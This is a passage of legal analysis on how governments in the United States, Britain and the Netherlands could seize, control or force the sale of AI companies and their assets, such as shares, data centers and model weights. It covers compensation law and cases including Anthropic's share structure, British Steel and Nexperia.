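In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont published a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The stock would go into a national investment fund, which would pay dividends to Americans and help finance housing and other public needs. An independent commission would manage the fund, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign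 Wealth Fund*. Congress has not passed the bill.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth. He also wants the public to be able to slow the technology down.

In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Ilya Somin replied that taking half of a company's stock is a taking, just as taking half of a house would be. He noted that in the cable box case, the Supreme Court required payment for a small part of one roof. He rejected the idea that calling the plan a tax changes this, because a government could then take over anyone's house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. Somin conceded that the line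 between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy, but he thought this plan was clearly a taking, partly because Sanders wants control as well as money.

He also objected that Sanders's reasoning would justify confiscating almost anything, since nearly every product relies on earlier people's knowledge. If AI companies had used copyrighted work illegally, he wrote, its owners should sue for damages, and giving the stock to the government would not compensate them.

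### The reply from tax law

Every tax takes property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has said repeatedly that taxes are not takings. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1916), it held that the Fifth Amendment does not limit Congress's taxing power, except where a supposed tax is so arbitrary that it is really a confiscation. A very high rate alone does not meet that exception. In 1934, the Court upheld a state tax on margarine even though the seller said it would destroy the business. The top federal estate tax rate was 77 percent from 1941 to 1976, so some heirs lost far more than half of the stock left to them, or its value.

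A defender of the bill could add that a young company can pay more easily in stock than in cash. If Congress can demand cash worth half of a company's value, the company might have to sell new shares to raise the money. Giving those shares directly to the government has a similar effect on the existing owners and saves the company from having to find buyers.

This is a serious argument, but it is stronger for a tax that companies could choose to pay in cash, because they could then avoid making the government a shareholder. If the government accepts only stock, the tax looks more like the demand for raisins in *Horne*, which was a taking. The small number of companies affected would also support Somin's position, because a few owners would bear a public burden.

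The bill could also be unconstitutional as a tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. Two states with equal populations would have to pay equal amounts, even if residents of one owned a hundred times as much AI stock. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether this rule would block a federal tax on wealth. The drafters may have anticipated this problem, since Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* describes a tax on companies' activity, and Congress does not have to divide taxes on doing business by population.

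If the bill is a valid tax, the government owes nothing. If it is an invalid tax, the companies should get their stock back. If it is a taking, the government could keep the stock but would have to pay its market value. Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion, so the compensation could come to about that much.

### Anthropic's two controlling shares

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, described a much cheaper way to gain control. He began with a company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each, all with equal votes. The government could take the whole company for $200 million, or take 51 percent of the shares for $102 million and still choose the directors, who appoint the executives.

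At many technology companies, the founders hold special shares with extra votes, so they can control the company without owning most of it. Porcaro argued that Anthropic is an extreme case. Two of its shares carry control of the company but no claim to its profits or assets, so the government might seize only those two and pay far less than the company's target valuation at the time, $1.4 trillion.

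Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, supports Porcaro's description. Lichtenberg (2026) gives some further terms in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
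| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

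This structure would defeat the 51 percent plan in Porcaro's simple example. The government could buy every Class A share for more than a trillion dollars and still lose a general vote. If Sanders's fund received only ordinary stock in Anthropic, it would likewise gain half the wealth without control, unless Congress also changed the voting rules.

The Class T share alone would let the government replace most of the board. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so officials would want the Class F share too. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If the government seized the founders' memberships, it could therefore lose the share's 50.1 percent of the vote three months later. It could instead take the share itself, but a court might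 then have to decide whether the votes passed to the new holder.

Controlling a company through its board is also slow. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust chooses directors but does not manage the company. The government would have to elect new directors, who would then have to direct or replace the executives. A stop order would be a much faster way to halt a dangerous training run. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, even after a takeover the directors would have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

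No statute clearly gives the president the power to seize shares in AI companies. The government has seized shares before, but from wartime enemies. In 1942, it took more than 90 percent of General Aniline and Film, an American chemical company linked to Germany's IG Farben, and it did not sell the shares until 1965. That wartime power over enemy property would not cover an American AI company with American founders. The steel companies' victory in 1952 also suggests that a court would block a president who acted without Congress.

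### What control is worth

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The share price then fell to $73.85 before closing at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At those prices, the company's value rose from about $1.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion in roughly a week. The amount a government would owe for taking all the shares could therefore differ by almost $600 billion depending on the day.

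The two controlling shares have no market price, so a court would need another way to value them. One guide is the control premium, the extra amount buyers pay for a stake that lets them run a company. In a 2004 study of 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries, the economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales reported that control was worth 14 percent of a company's stock market value on average, but only a percent or two in the United States.

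At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1 percent stake would be worth $15 billion and a 14 percent stake $210 billion, both far below the price of the whole company.

The government would argue for less than $15 billion. A control premium mostly reflects what the person in control can gain at other shareholders' expense. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the founders' special share pays them nothing. If the founders could not lawfully sell that share, they would also struggle to show what a willing buyer would have paid for it. The owner's-loss rule would exclude the military value of controlling Anthropic.

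The founders could reply that the vote protected their other property. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which would have been worth about $25.5 billion on November 30. If the seizure cut the share price by 20 percent, each would lose about $5 billion. When the government takes part of a tract of land, the owner can also recover compensation for any resulting loss in the value of the rest. But courts normally require both parts to have the same owner, and the founders' company owns the Class F share, while the founders themselves own the Class A shares.

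### What the other shareholders could claim

Anthropic's public shareholders would have a harder time claiming compensation. They would keep all their shares, so a fall in the share price would look like an indirect loss. Anthropic had also warned them that their votes generally could not change any outcome. Porcaro adds that it had warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests.

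The 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG created another obstacle. The government lent AIG $85 billion and demanded nearly 80 percent of the company in return. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued for tens of billions of dollars. The trial judge found in 2015 that the government had no authority to demand the shares but awarded nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. British judges used similar reasoning about the nationalized bank Northern Rock. In 2017, the Federal Circuit held that Starr could not bring the claim because any right to sue over the shares belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to.

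If the government controlled Anthropic's board, the board would be unlikely to sue the government, but shareholders could ask to sue on the company's behalf. The Federal Circuit allowed such a suit in *First Hartford Corporation Pension Plan v. United States* (1999), where the federal agency that controlled a failed bank was also accused of harming it.

Their claim would be much stronger if officials used their control to take the company's property. Suppose the new directors gave defense agencies free use of the chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. The company would lose $15 billion in a year, as much as the low estimate for both controlling shares. A court could treat this as a taking of the company's computing, no matter who had approved it. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, would also let shareholders challenge directors who favored the party that controlled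 them.

A court might go further and consider how the government used its control, whatever form the seizure took. If officials replaced the board and then ran the company for the government's purposes, they would be doing much the same as the officials who ran the Pewee Coal Company's mine. The court could hold that the government had taken the whole business for as long as officials ran it, and award compensation for its use. The government would reply that it had bought two shares and that the company was still working for its shareholders. That reply would be believable if Anthropic kept its customers and set its own prices, but not if it became a military laboratory.

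Porcaro called the idea novel and expected lawsuits, departing engineers and a skeptical court. His argument is strongest if the government only wants to prevent something, such as the release of a dangerous model. It could then pay for the votes and leave most of the company's income alone. If it wanted to use the company's compute and model weights, paying for each could eliminate the discount.

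### TikTok and forced sales

The government can also order an owner to sell control of a company. In April 2024, a federal law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok to an approved buyer or see the app banned in the United States. TikTok argued that this was a taking. In *TakeTok*, Marien disagreed and compared the law to antitrust orders that make monopolies sell parts of their business. He argued that a foreign company in a field that affects national security should expect such rules, which would defeat its claim under the *Penn Central* test.

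The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's takings claim in December 2024. TikTok had argued that the law would destroy the whole value of its American business. The court replied that TikTok had not shown a total loss, because ByteDance could sell TikTok in whole or in part. TikTok called a sale impractical, but the court attributed that largely to China's export restrictions. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only the free speech challenge.

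The decision would help a government that ordered a foreign investor to sell its stake in an AI developer. The investor would receive whatever the buyer paid, even if a short deadline and few approved buyers led to a low price. The government would have more trouble if it ordered Anthropic's founders to sell their controlling share to one named buyer for a token sum, since that would look like a compulsory purchase for the buyer's benefit. If the government named itself as the buyer, it would be taking the share.

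### Stakes that companies agree to sell

The Trump administration has acquired shares in several companies by agreement. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) lists a 15 percent stake worth $400 million in the rare earths company MP Materials, a 10 percent stake in Trilogy Metals, and a 40 percent stake in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. Somin wrote that the administration had also been considering stakes in major AI companies.

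In the best-known deal, the government agreed in August 2025 to buy just under 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which was below that day's market price. The money came from federal grants and contract funds that Intel had already won but not yet received. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so its stake gave it little control over the company.

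A company that signs such an agreement has usually given up any takings claim. To bring one, Intel would have had to show that it had no real choice, and it accepted the government's money. It could have argued that it received nothing new for its shares, because the government had already promised that money, and that President Trump had called for its chief executive to resign two weeks before the deal.

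Pressure on Anthropic could be even harder to prove. Any four of its seven founders can direct the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If officials persuaded four founders to vote their way, the government would not have taken any shares that it had to pay for.

A company might do better to challenge the government's authority than to demand compensation. Press found that the Pentagon had never stated a legal basis for its stakes and that its likely justifications were weak. If a court ruled that the government lacked authority, it might cancel the deal and order the shares returned, but the company would probably have to return the money too.

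## British compensation law from a requisitioned hotel to a steelworks

Britain has no equivalent of the Takings Clause. When the British government takes property, the owner's right to payment usually comes from an Act of Parliament, and Parliament can set low terms in advance or cancel the right afterward. If the government took an AI company's data center in Britain, the company would probably receive some compensation, but it would have less control over the amount than in the United States.

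### A hotel in London and oil installations in Burma

In the spring of 1916, the War Office wanted De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London as a headquarters for the Royal Flying Corps. It tried to rent the building but couldn't agree on a price with the owners, so it took the hotel under wartime regulations. Officials told the owners they could ask a commission for a voluntary payment but had no right to be paid. The owners moved out under protest and sued.

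The government argued that the royal prerogative, the powers ministers exercise in the monarch's name without Parliament's permission, let it take property for the defense of the country without paying. In *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously disagreed. The Defence Act 1842 already allowed the government to take land for defense and required it to pay. Once Parliament had set those conditions, ministers couldn't avoid them by using the prerogative instead, so the hotel's owners were entitled to payment. The American steel companies used a similar argument in 1952, but to get their mills back.

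But their victory depended on a statute. Three months later, Parliament passed an Indemnity Act that blocked most lawsuits over wartime seizures and sent owners to a special tribunal. Before the next war, Parliament set the terms of payment in the Compensation (Defence) Act 1939. The owner of requisitioned land received the rent a tenant would have agreed to just before the seizure, plus the cost of repairing damage, but nothing for lost customers. The Kimball family would therefore have received less for its laundry under the British Act than it did under American law.

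In March 1942, British forces in Burma destroyed oil installations around Rangoon shortly before the Japanese army arrived. No statute covered the destruction. The Burmah Oil Company and its subsidiaries later claimed compensation, but the government had already made some voluntary payments for war damage in Burma and considered the matter closed.

In *Burmah Oil Co v Lord Advocate* (decided 1964, reported 1965), the House of Lords ruled for the companies by three votes to two. The majority accepted that the army had acted lawfully under the prerogative, but held that the government had to pay for property it deliberately destroyed to keep it from the enemy, though not for damage done in the fighting itself. The American oil companies in *Caltex* had lost on similar facts. Viscount Radcliffe, dissenting, thought payment should be a matter for Parliament, "those who fill and empty the public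 purse".

Parliament soon passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished any common-law right to compensation for property that the government lawfully damages or destroys during a war, or when it expects one to break out. The Act covered past as well as future destruction and directed courts to dismiss pending claims. Before the companies sued, officials had warned them that the government would seek such a law if they won.

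Congress could not have done the same to an American owner who had won under the Fifth Amendment, because a statute can't cancel a constitutional right. The oil companies had no higher law to rely on, and Britain did not let individuals take complaints to the European human rights institutions until 1966.

The 1965 Act is still in force. If British officials wiped a model's weights during a war to stop an enemy from capturing them, the developer would have no common-law claim. The Act does not cover property that the government takes and uses, so it would not prevent a claim for rent on a requisitioned data center.

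### The fair-balance test

The Human Rights Act 1998 has let owners rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts since 2000. Article 1 of the Convention's first protocol protects the property of people and companies. It lets a state take property in the public interest, or control its use, provided the state strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights.

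In *L1T FM Holdings* (2025), the Court of Appeal explained that a state that deprives someone of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, and that only exceptional circumstances justify paying nothing. The court also explained that the state normally owes nothing when it only controls how an owner uses property, even if the owner loses a lot of money. American law draws a similar line between seizures and restrictions, but British judges treat it less strictly and apply essentially the same fairness test to both.

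Fair compensation can also be less than market value. If the government takes a single property for a limited local purpose, it will probably have to pay something close to the full price. It has much more freedom when it acts for what one judge called reasons of "high politics". A government that seized a data center during a national emergency would argue that it had acted for such reasons, and the owner would reply that it had taken a single building for a limited purpose.

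*L1T FM Holdings* shows how far the courts will defer to the government on national security. In January 2021, the investment group LetterOne, whose ultimate owners were Russian, paid £100 for a company that was not yet operating. It then invested £143.7 million to build a broadband network in the east of England. Before the purchase, an official told the group that she "could not imagine" the government intervening. In December 2022, a minister ordered the group to sell the company because Russia might put pressure on LetterOne's owners.

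By August 2023, Virgin Media O2 was the only viable bidder left. LetterOne said bidders had offered too little because they knew it had to sell, and asked the government to pay the difference between the sale price and the fair market value. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim. LetterOne had sold on the open market and kept the proceeds, and Parliament had given ministers a power to provide financial help but no duty to compensate. The judges also worried that working out a fair value would be slow and complicated, and could delay action to protect national security.

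That last concern matters for AI, since the value of a private AI company is especially hard to establish. But it is a weak reason to deny compensation altogether, because the government could require the sale first and argue about the price later, as American law allows.

### How Parliament can lower the price

Parliament can also reduce compensation by setting the valuation method. When it nationalized aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977, it based the payments on what their shares would have been worth over the six months ending in February 1974. The former owners said this was far too little, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaints by a majority, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of parliamentary debates.

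An early valuation date can protect taxpayers if the threat of nationalization has distorted the share price. It could also greatly reduce what the owners of a fast-growing AI company receive. Anthropic raised money in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, and its share sale in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion. If Parliament nationalized a company that had grown at that rate and used a valuation date 14 months old, the owners would receive about an eighth of its current value.

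Northern Rock's shareholders did worse. The mortgage bank ran short of funding in 2007 and survived on emergency loans of about £25 billion from the Bank of England. The government nationalized it in February 2008. Parliament required the valuer to assume that the government had withdrawn its support and would provide no more, and under the compensation rules the valuer also had to assume that the bank was insolvent and could not stay in business. On those assumptions, the valuer decided that the shares, which had last traded at 90 pence, were worth nothing.

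The shareholders argued that the bank's assets exceeded its debts and that it had only needed time. British judges held that the bank would have collapsed without public money, so shareholders had no right to the value that the government's loans had preserved. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint in 2012.

The same assumption could eliminate compensation for an AI company. Suppose a British developer can't pay its suppliers, the government lends it £1 billion, and Parliament then nationalizes it.

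| In millions of pounds | As a going concern | Assuming the government withdraws its loan |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips, buildings and models | 4,000 | 2,400, in a quick sale |
| Debts, including the government's loan | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Value of the shares | 1,000 | 0 |

The shareholders lose £1 billion because the valuer has to assume a rushed sale that never took place. That assumption is defensible if the company would have failed without the loan. Parliament would find it harder to justify an assumption that removed value the developer had created without help, such as that no model could ever be released. But even that might be fair if the developer's model was so dangerous that a regulator would have refused to license it anyway.

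### Emergency regulations

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers their broadest power to act without waiting for a new law. They can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the country's security, and existing powers are not enough. The regulations can requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". They can also ban specified activities, presumably including training an AI model.

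A large cyberattack by an AI system could meet the Act's conditions, since the harms listed in the Act include disruption to energy supplies and communications. A general fear of what a future model might do would be a weaker case, because the emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen.

The words "with or without compensation" give ministers only limited freedom to refuse payment, because the regulations must be proportionate and compatible with the Convention, and courts can strike them down if they aren't. A minister who requisitioned a data center for 90 days and offered nothing would need to explain why the case was exceptional. A decision to pay nothing for destroying a model that was attacking hospitals would be easier to defend.

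The regulations also lapse after 30 days, so a 90-day seizure would need three sets, and Parliament must approve each set within seven days of receiving it. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government relied on other legislation instead of these powers, and it might do the same in an AI emergency.

### British Steel

The Chinese company Jingye bought British Steel in March 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). Five years later, the government feared that Jingye would close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe in northern England, which were the last in Britain and might never work again if they went cold. Parliament met on Saturday, April 12, 2025, and passed a bill to keep the furnaces running, which became law that day (Hansard, *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill*, 2025).

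The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 lets a minister direct a steelmaker to keep using its equipment. The directions can require the company to hire people or make payments, and can forbid it to start insolvency proceedings. A manager who disobeys without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years. If the company doesn't comply, or seems unlikely to, the minister can take control of the equipment.

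The British Act's payment terms strongly favor the government. The minister may set up a compensation scheme but does not have to. If the minister takes direct control, the government can recover its expenses from the company or from other companies in the same group. In the American coal mine case, by contrast, the judges disagreed about how much of the mine's losses the government should bear.

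The government took control of British Steel's operations by issuing directions, but left the shares with Jingye. In May 2025, it said it was working on compensation rules (Hansard, *British Steel*, 2025), and it was still working on them in November. In March 2026, a minister said an independent assessment would decide what compensation was due, "if any", once the intervention ended (Parallel Parliament, *Jingye Group*, 2026).

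The government nationalized British Steel instead of returning it. A second Act became law on July 15, 2026, and the company passed into public ownership the next day. Minister Blair McDougall told Parliament that the government had made the transfer outside working hours and before showing members the regulations, partly because of commercial and diplomatic sensitivities. According to Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026), McDougall said an independent valuer would be appointed through regulations in the autumn to decide what Jingye was owed, and that the amount "could be nil".

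A valuer could value British Steel at nil without a special assumption like the one used for Northern Rock. The company had been losing money for some time, and the valuer must also take account of its environmental, pension and safety liabilities, as Eurometal's *UK nationalisation bill heads for final Commons consideration* reports. An AI company could face a similar problem if it had promised to rent far more computing than its current customers paid for. The valuer would have to decide whether those contracts were a burden or the basis of a very profitable business.

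Jingye wants compensation for all its losses. It said it had invested heavily for years and that the government was offering "virtually zero", according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026). It has also begun consultations under an investment treaty between Britain and China. *L1T FM Holdings* suggests that a British court would not refund past spending just because the government had forced the owner out, so Jingye would need to show what British Steel was worth when it lost the company.

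One proposal to limit the bill would have stopped the government from spending more than £500 million on compensation and financial support without a further vote. Its sponsor said that was roughly what it cost to keep Scunthorpe running for a year (Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*). Members of Parliament rejected the limit by 287 votes to 157 (Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*).

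On September 8, 2026, the UK Parliament's list of regulations made under the new Act, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026), contained two that transferred British Steel and none about compensation. Jingye had repeated its demand two weeks earlier. As of early December, almost 20 months after the government took control, there was no public sign of a valuation or payment.

### Seizing a British data center

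In the earlier American example, the government requisitioned 100,000 chips for 90 days, the owner claimed $1.83 billion before interest, and the government offered $933 million. An American court would have to decide the chips' fair rental value for itself. In Britain, the regulations could fix the payment at the lower figure, and a court would ask only whether that figure was reasonably related to what the government had taken. The court could well accept it without deciding that it was the best estimate.

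Some owners would recover more in Britain than in the United States. If the British government used ordinary compulsory purchase, the procedure for roads and other public works, it would have to pay for moving costs and lost profits as well as the property. American owners generally can't recover moving costs or lost profits when the government takes their premises permanently. But ordinary compulsory purchase is too slow for most emergencies.

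A British owner would also have a simpler claim than an American one if officials seized the data center without legal authority. In the United States, the government can argue that it owes no compensation for an unauthorized taking, as it did in *Darby*. In Britain, an official who occupies a building without authority is trespassing, and since 1947 owners have been able to sue the government for such wrongs much as they would sue a private company. Parliament could take away this advantage by passing another Indemnity Act.

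### Stopping a training run

A British order to stop training would be a control of use, so a large developer would probably recover nothing, as in the United States. The developer would lose a few months of work on one product but keep its chips and customers.

A small developer might have a better case. In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2018), officials had cut a man's salmon catch in the Severn Estuary from about 600 a year to 30 or fewer to protect the fish. Although he kept his fishing rights, the Supreme Court held that officials had to compensate him because the limit had made those rights almost worthless and he bore most of the burden.

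A start-up with one model and no other income could compare itself to the fisherman. It would not have to argue about whether a 90-day ban counts as a total loss, a question that is a serious obstacle in American law. Its claim would be harder to make because the limits on salmon continued year after year, while a training ban might end before the company ran out of money. The government could also argue that AI investors know they risk regulation. The trial judge in LetterOne's case made a similar point about large investors in national infrastructure, although the Court of Appeal found some force in criticisms of that reasoning.

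### Holding weights

Officials who took the only drives containing a model would clearly have deprived the developer of property, but if they only made a copy, the developer would first have to show that it owned something they had taken. English courts have been reluctant to treat confidential information as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1978), a student who got hold of an exam paper in advance was acquitted of stealing the information in it. An American developer would be in a stronger position because the US Supreme Court has held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets.

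Copyright might help a British developer more than an American one. British law gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever arranged for their creation, even if there was no human author. It's uncertain whether this rule covers model weights, and the government has considered abolishing it.

A developer that gives weights to Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, should get the institute's promises in writing. LetterOne accepted that an official's encouraging remark did not bind the government. A contract limiting what officials may do with the weights would give the developer a claim that does not depend on the fair-balance test.

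### Why Parliament has the last word

The American and British systems differ most when a legislature deliberately sets compensation too low. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), Congress wanted to buy a company's lock and dam without paying for the company's right to collect tolls. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for that right too, because courts, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. In the United States, a valuation rule like Northern Rock's would face the same objection if it excluded something the owner actually had.

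British courts can't overrule an Act of Parliament. They can interpret it in the owner's favour, and they presume that Parliament intends to pay compensation unless it clearly provides otherwise. If an Act plainly breaches the Convention, they can only issue a declaration of incompatibility, as the Institute for Government explains. The Act remains in force, so the owner may still receive nothing.

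A government that wants to avoid paying therefore has a reason to prefer a new Act to emergency regulations, which a court can strike down. Parliament can pass an Act almost as quickly, as it did with the steel legislation of April 2025. An owner could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which can order Britain to pay, but Northern Rock's shareholders waited more than four years for a ruling, and they lost.

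## The Dutch order over Nexperia and compensation rules in other countries

In September 2025, the Dutch government gave itself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government took no shares and let the factories keep running, but Wingtech wants €6.8 billion in compensation. Wingtech is relying on an investment treaty, which can give a foreign owner a claim that local owners don't have.

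### Fifty days under a 1952 law

Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and makes simple chips for cars and electronics. It produces most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut, package and test the chips. Wingtech paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) for Nexperia between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

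On September 30, 2025, Economic Affairs Minister Vincent Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used before. He gave his reasons in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025). Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had allegedly been moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. Karremans feared that Europe would lose the ability to make Nexperia's chips.

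The Act's original text, *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (Staatsblad, 1952), lets a minister forbid an owner to alter, move or process goods, or change their use, without permission. It defines goods to include intangible property, so a similar order could probably cover model weights. For up to a year, the Nexperia order let Karremans block decisions that might harm the company's production capacity, expertise or survival. The Dutch government stressed in *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) that regular production could continue.

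The day after the order, several Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. The court suspended Zhang and gave a temporary director the deciding vote on the board. It also put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a manager it appointed, which left Wingtech owning the company without controlling it.

China responded on October 4 by requiring licenses for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers ran short of chips and some had to halt production, according to Karremans's second letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Karremans suspended the order on November 19, the date of the letter, after exports had resumed. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the suspension a constructive step. Nexperia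 still had to tell the minister if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites, and the court's measures remained in place.

### The lawsuits and the amounts

Wingtech gave the Dutch government notice of a treaty claim on October 15, 2025, which started a six-month negotiation period. DutchNews' *Wingtech demands €6.8b compensation for Nexperia intervention* (2026) reported in May that the company blamed the government for $1 billion in losses, disrupted supply chains and a threat to its stock market listing. Legal experts doubted that Wingtech would recover the full €6.8 billion it demanded, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of an award or a settlement.

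Wingtech is demanding about $8 billion, nearly 80 percent more than it paid for Nexperia, and it still owns the shares. It would have to show how much of their value it has permanently lost. That loss could soon become easier to estimate. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that the court-appointed officials plan to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. A sale at a good price would shrink Wingtech's claim.

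The Enterprise Chamber has kept Wingtech from controlling Nexperia for much longer than the minister's order lasted. In February 2026, it ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia and extended its emergency measures. Caixin's *Dutch Court Orders Probe Into Nexperia, Keeps Wingtech Frozen Out* (2026) gives no end date for the extension. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026) reports that the court saw valid reasons to doubt both the earlier management and some of Wingtech's conduct since October 2025.

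Wingtech has also sued in China. Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) describes its case against three Nexperia companies and three Dutch executives. The law lets Chinese companies seek damages from those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and its control of Nexperia restored. The Chinese court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets.

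In November 2026, Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese arm in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). The Enterprise Chamber then ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims it had filed in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

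The Chinese lawsuit should worry companies that obey government orders. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a cloud company from liability when it fills a priority order, but a Chinese court might ignore that protection. A Chinese customer whose work the company had postponed could then try to recover its losses from any assets the company had in China.

### When a veto becomes an expropriation

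A veto over moving machines abroad is normally a control of use, because the owner can still run the factory, collect the profits and sell its shares. If the minister could also veto budgets, appointments and dividends, and regularly did so, the owner would have little left beyond formal ownership of its shares. Courts in most legal systems would then at least consider whether the state had expropriated the company.

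Karremans insisted that the order was not a takeover. He compared the state to a supervisor that could stop harmful decisions but did not manage the company. That describes the order fairly well, but it fits the court's measures much less well, because they took away Wingtech's votes and its choice of chief executive. The judges, however, imposed those measures at the request of Nexperia's own directors, in a dispute over alleged mismanagement.

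An Australian case shows how a court might treat a government that took such control for itself. In 1947, Australia's parliament passed a law to nationalize private banks, which also let the government replace the banks' directors with its own nominees. The High Court held the following year that replacing the directors in this way was an acquisition of property, even if the shareholders kept their shares for the time being. Justice Owen Dixon called it a "circuitous device" for getting the substance of ownership without paying for it.

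A government that appointed an AI developer's directors would have the same difficulty. But a government that only required the developer to get permission before moving its weights abroad would have a good argument that it was controlling their use. American courts would probably treat such a rule as a regulatory taking at most, and European judges would apply the fair-balance test.

### What Dutch law would pay

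The Dutch Constitution requires full compensation for expropriation, assured in advance unless the matter is urgent. For restrictions on property, it requires full or partial compensation only where a statute provides for it. The Goods Availability Act, as passed in 1952, does so by requiring the state to compensate owners and users for losses caused by an order. If the state and the claimant can't agree on the amount, a commission makes a final decision.

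The Dutch Act's wording is generous by American standards. The owners of the closed gold mines received no compensation because the government had not taken their property, but under the Dutch Act they would only have needed to show that the order caused their losses. An AI developer ordered to stop using its chips for training could rely on the same Dutch rule.

The state might argue that the general rule on lawful official acts, published in Staatsblad (2013), should apply instead. Under that rule, an owner can recover only losses that exceed normal business risks and burden it disproportionately compared with others. The state could then say that a company developing very powerful AI should expect some interruptions.

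Under either rule, Wingtech would struggle to show that the order caused its losses. The order lasted 50 days and did not stop regular production. Wingtech lost control of Nexperia because of a ruling by the Enterprise Chamber, and the Chinese government disrupted the supply of chips. Dutch law makes the state pay for harm from court rulings only in exceptional cases. Unless Karremans used the order to block a valuable decision, a Dutch commission might award very little.

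Wingtech could recover more if a Dutch court found the order unlawful, because the state would then owe damages for a wrongful act. In the United States, by contrast, the government may not have to compensate the owner for an unauthorized taking. Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, asked Karremans which emergency had justified the order. He replied that the Act did not require a specific emergency to be in sight, as long as one was conceivable.

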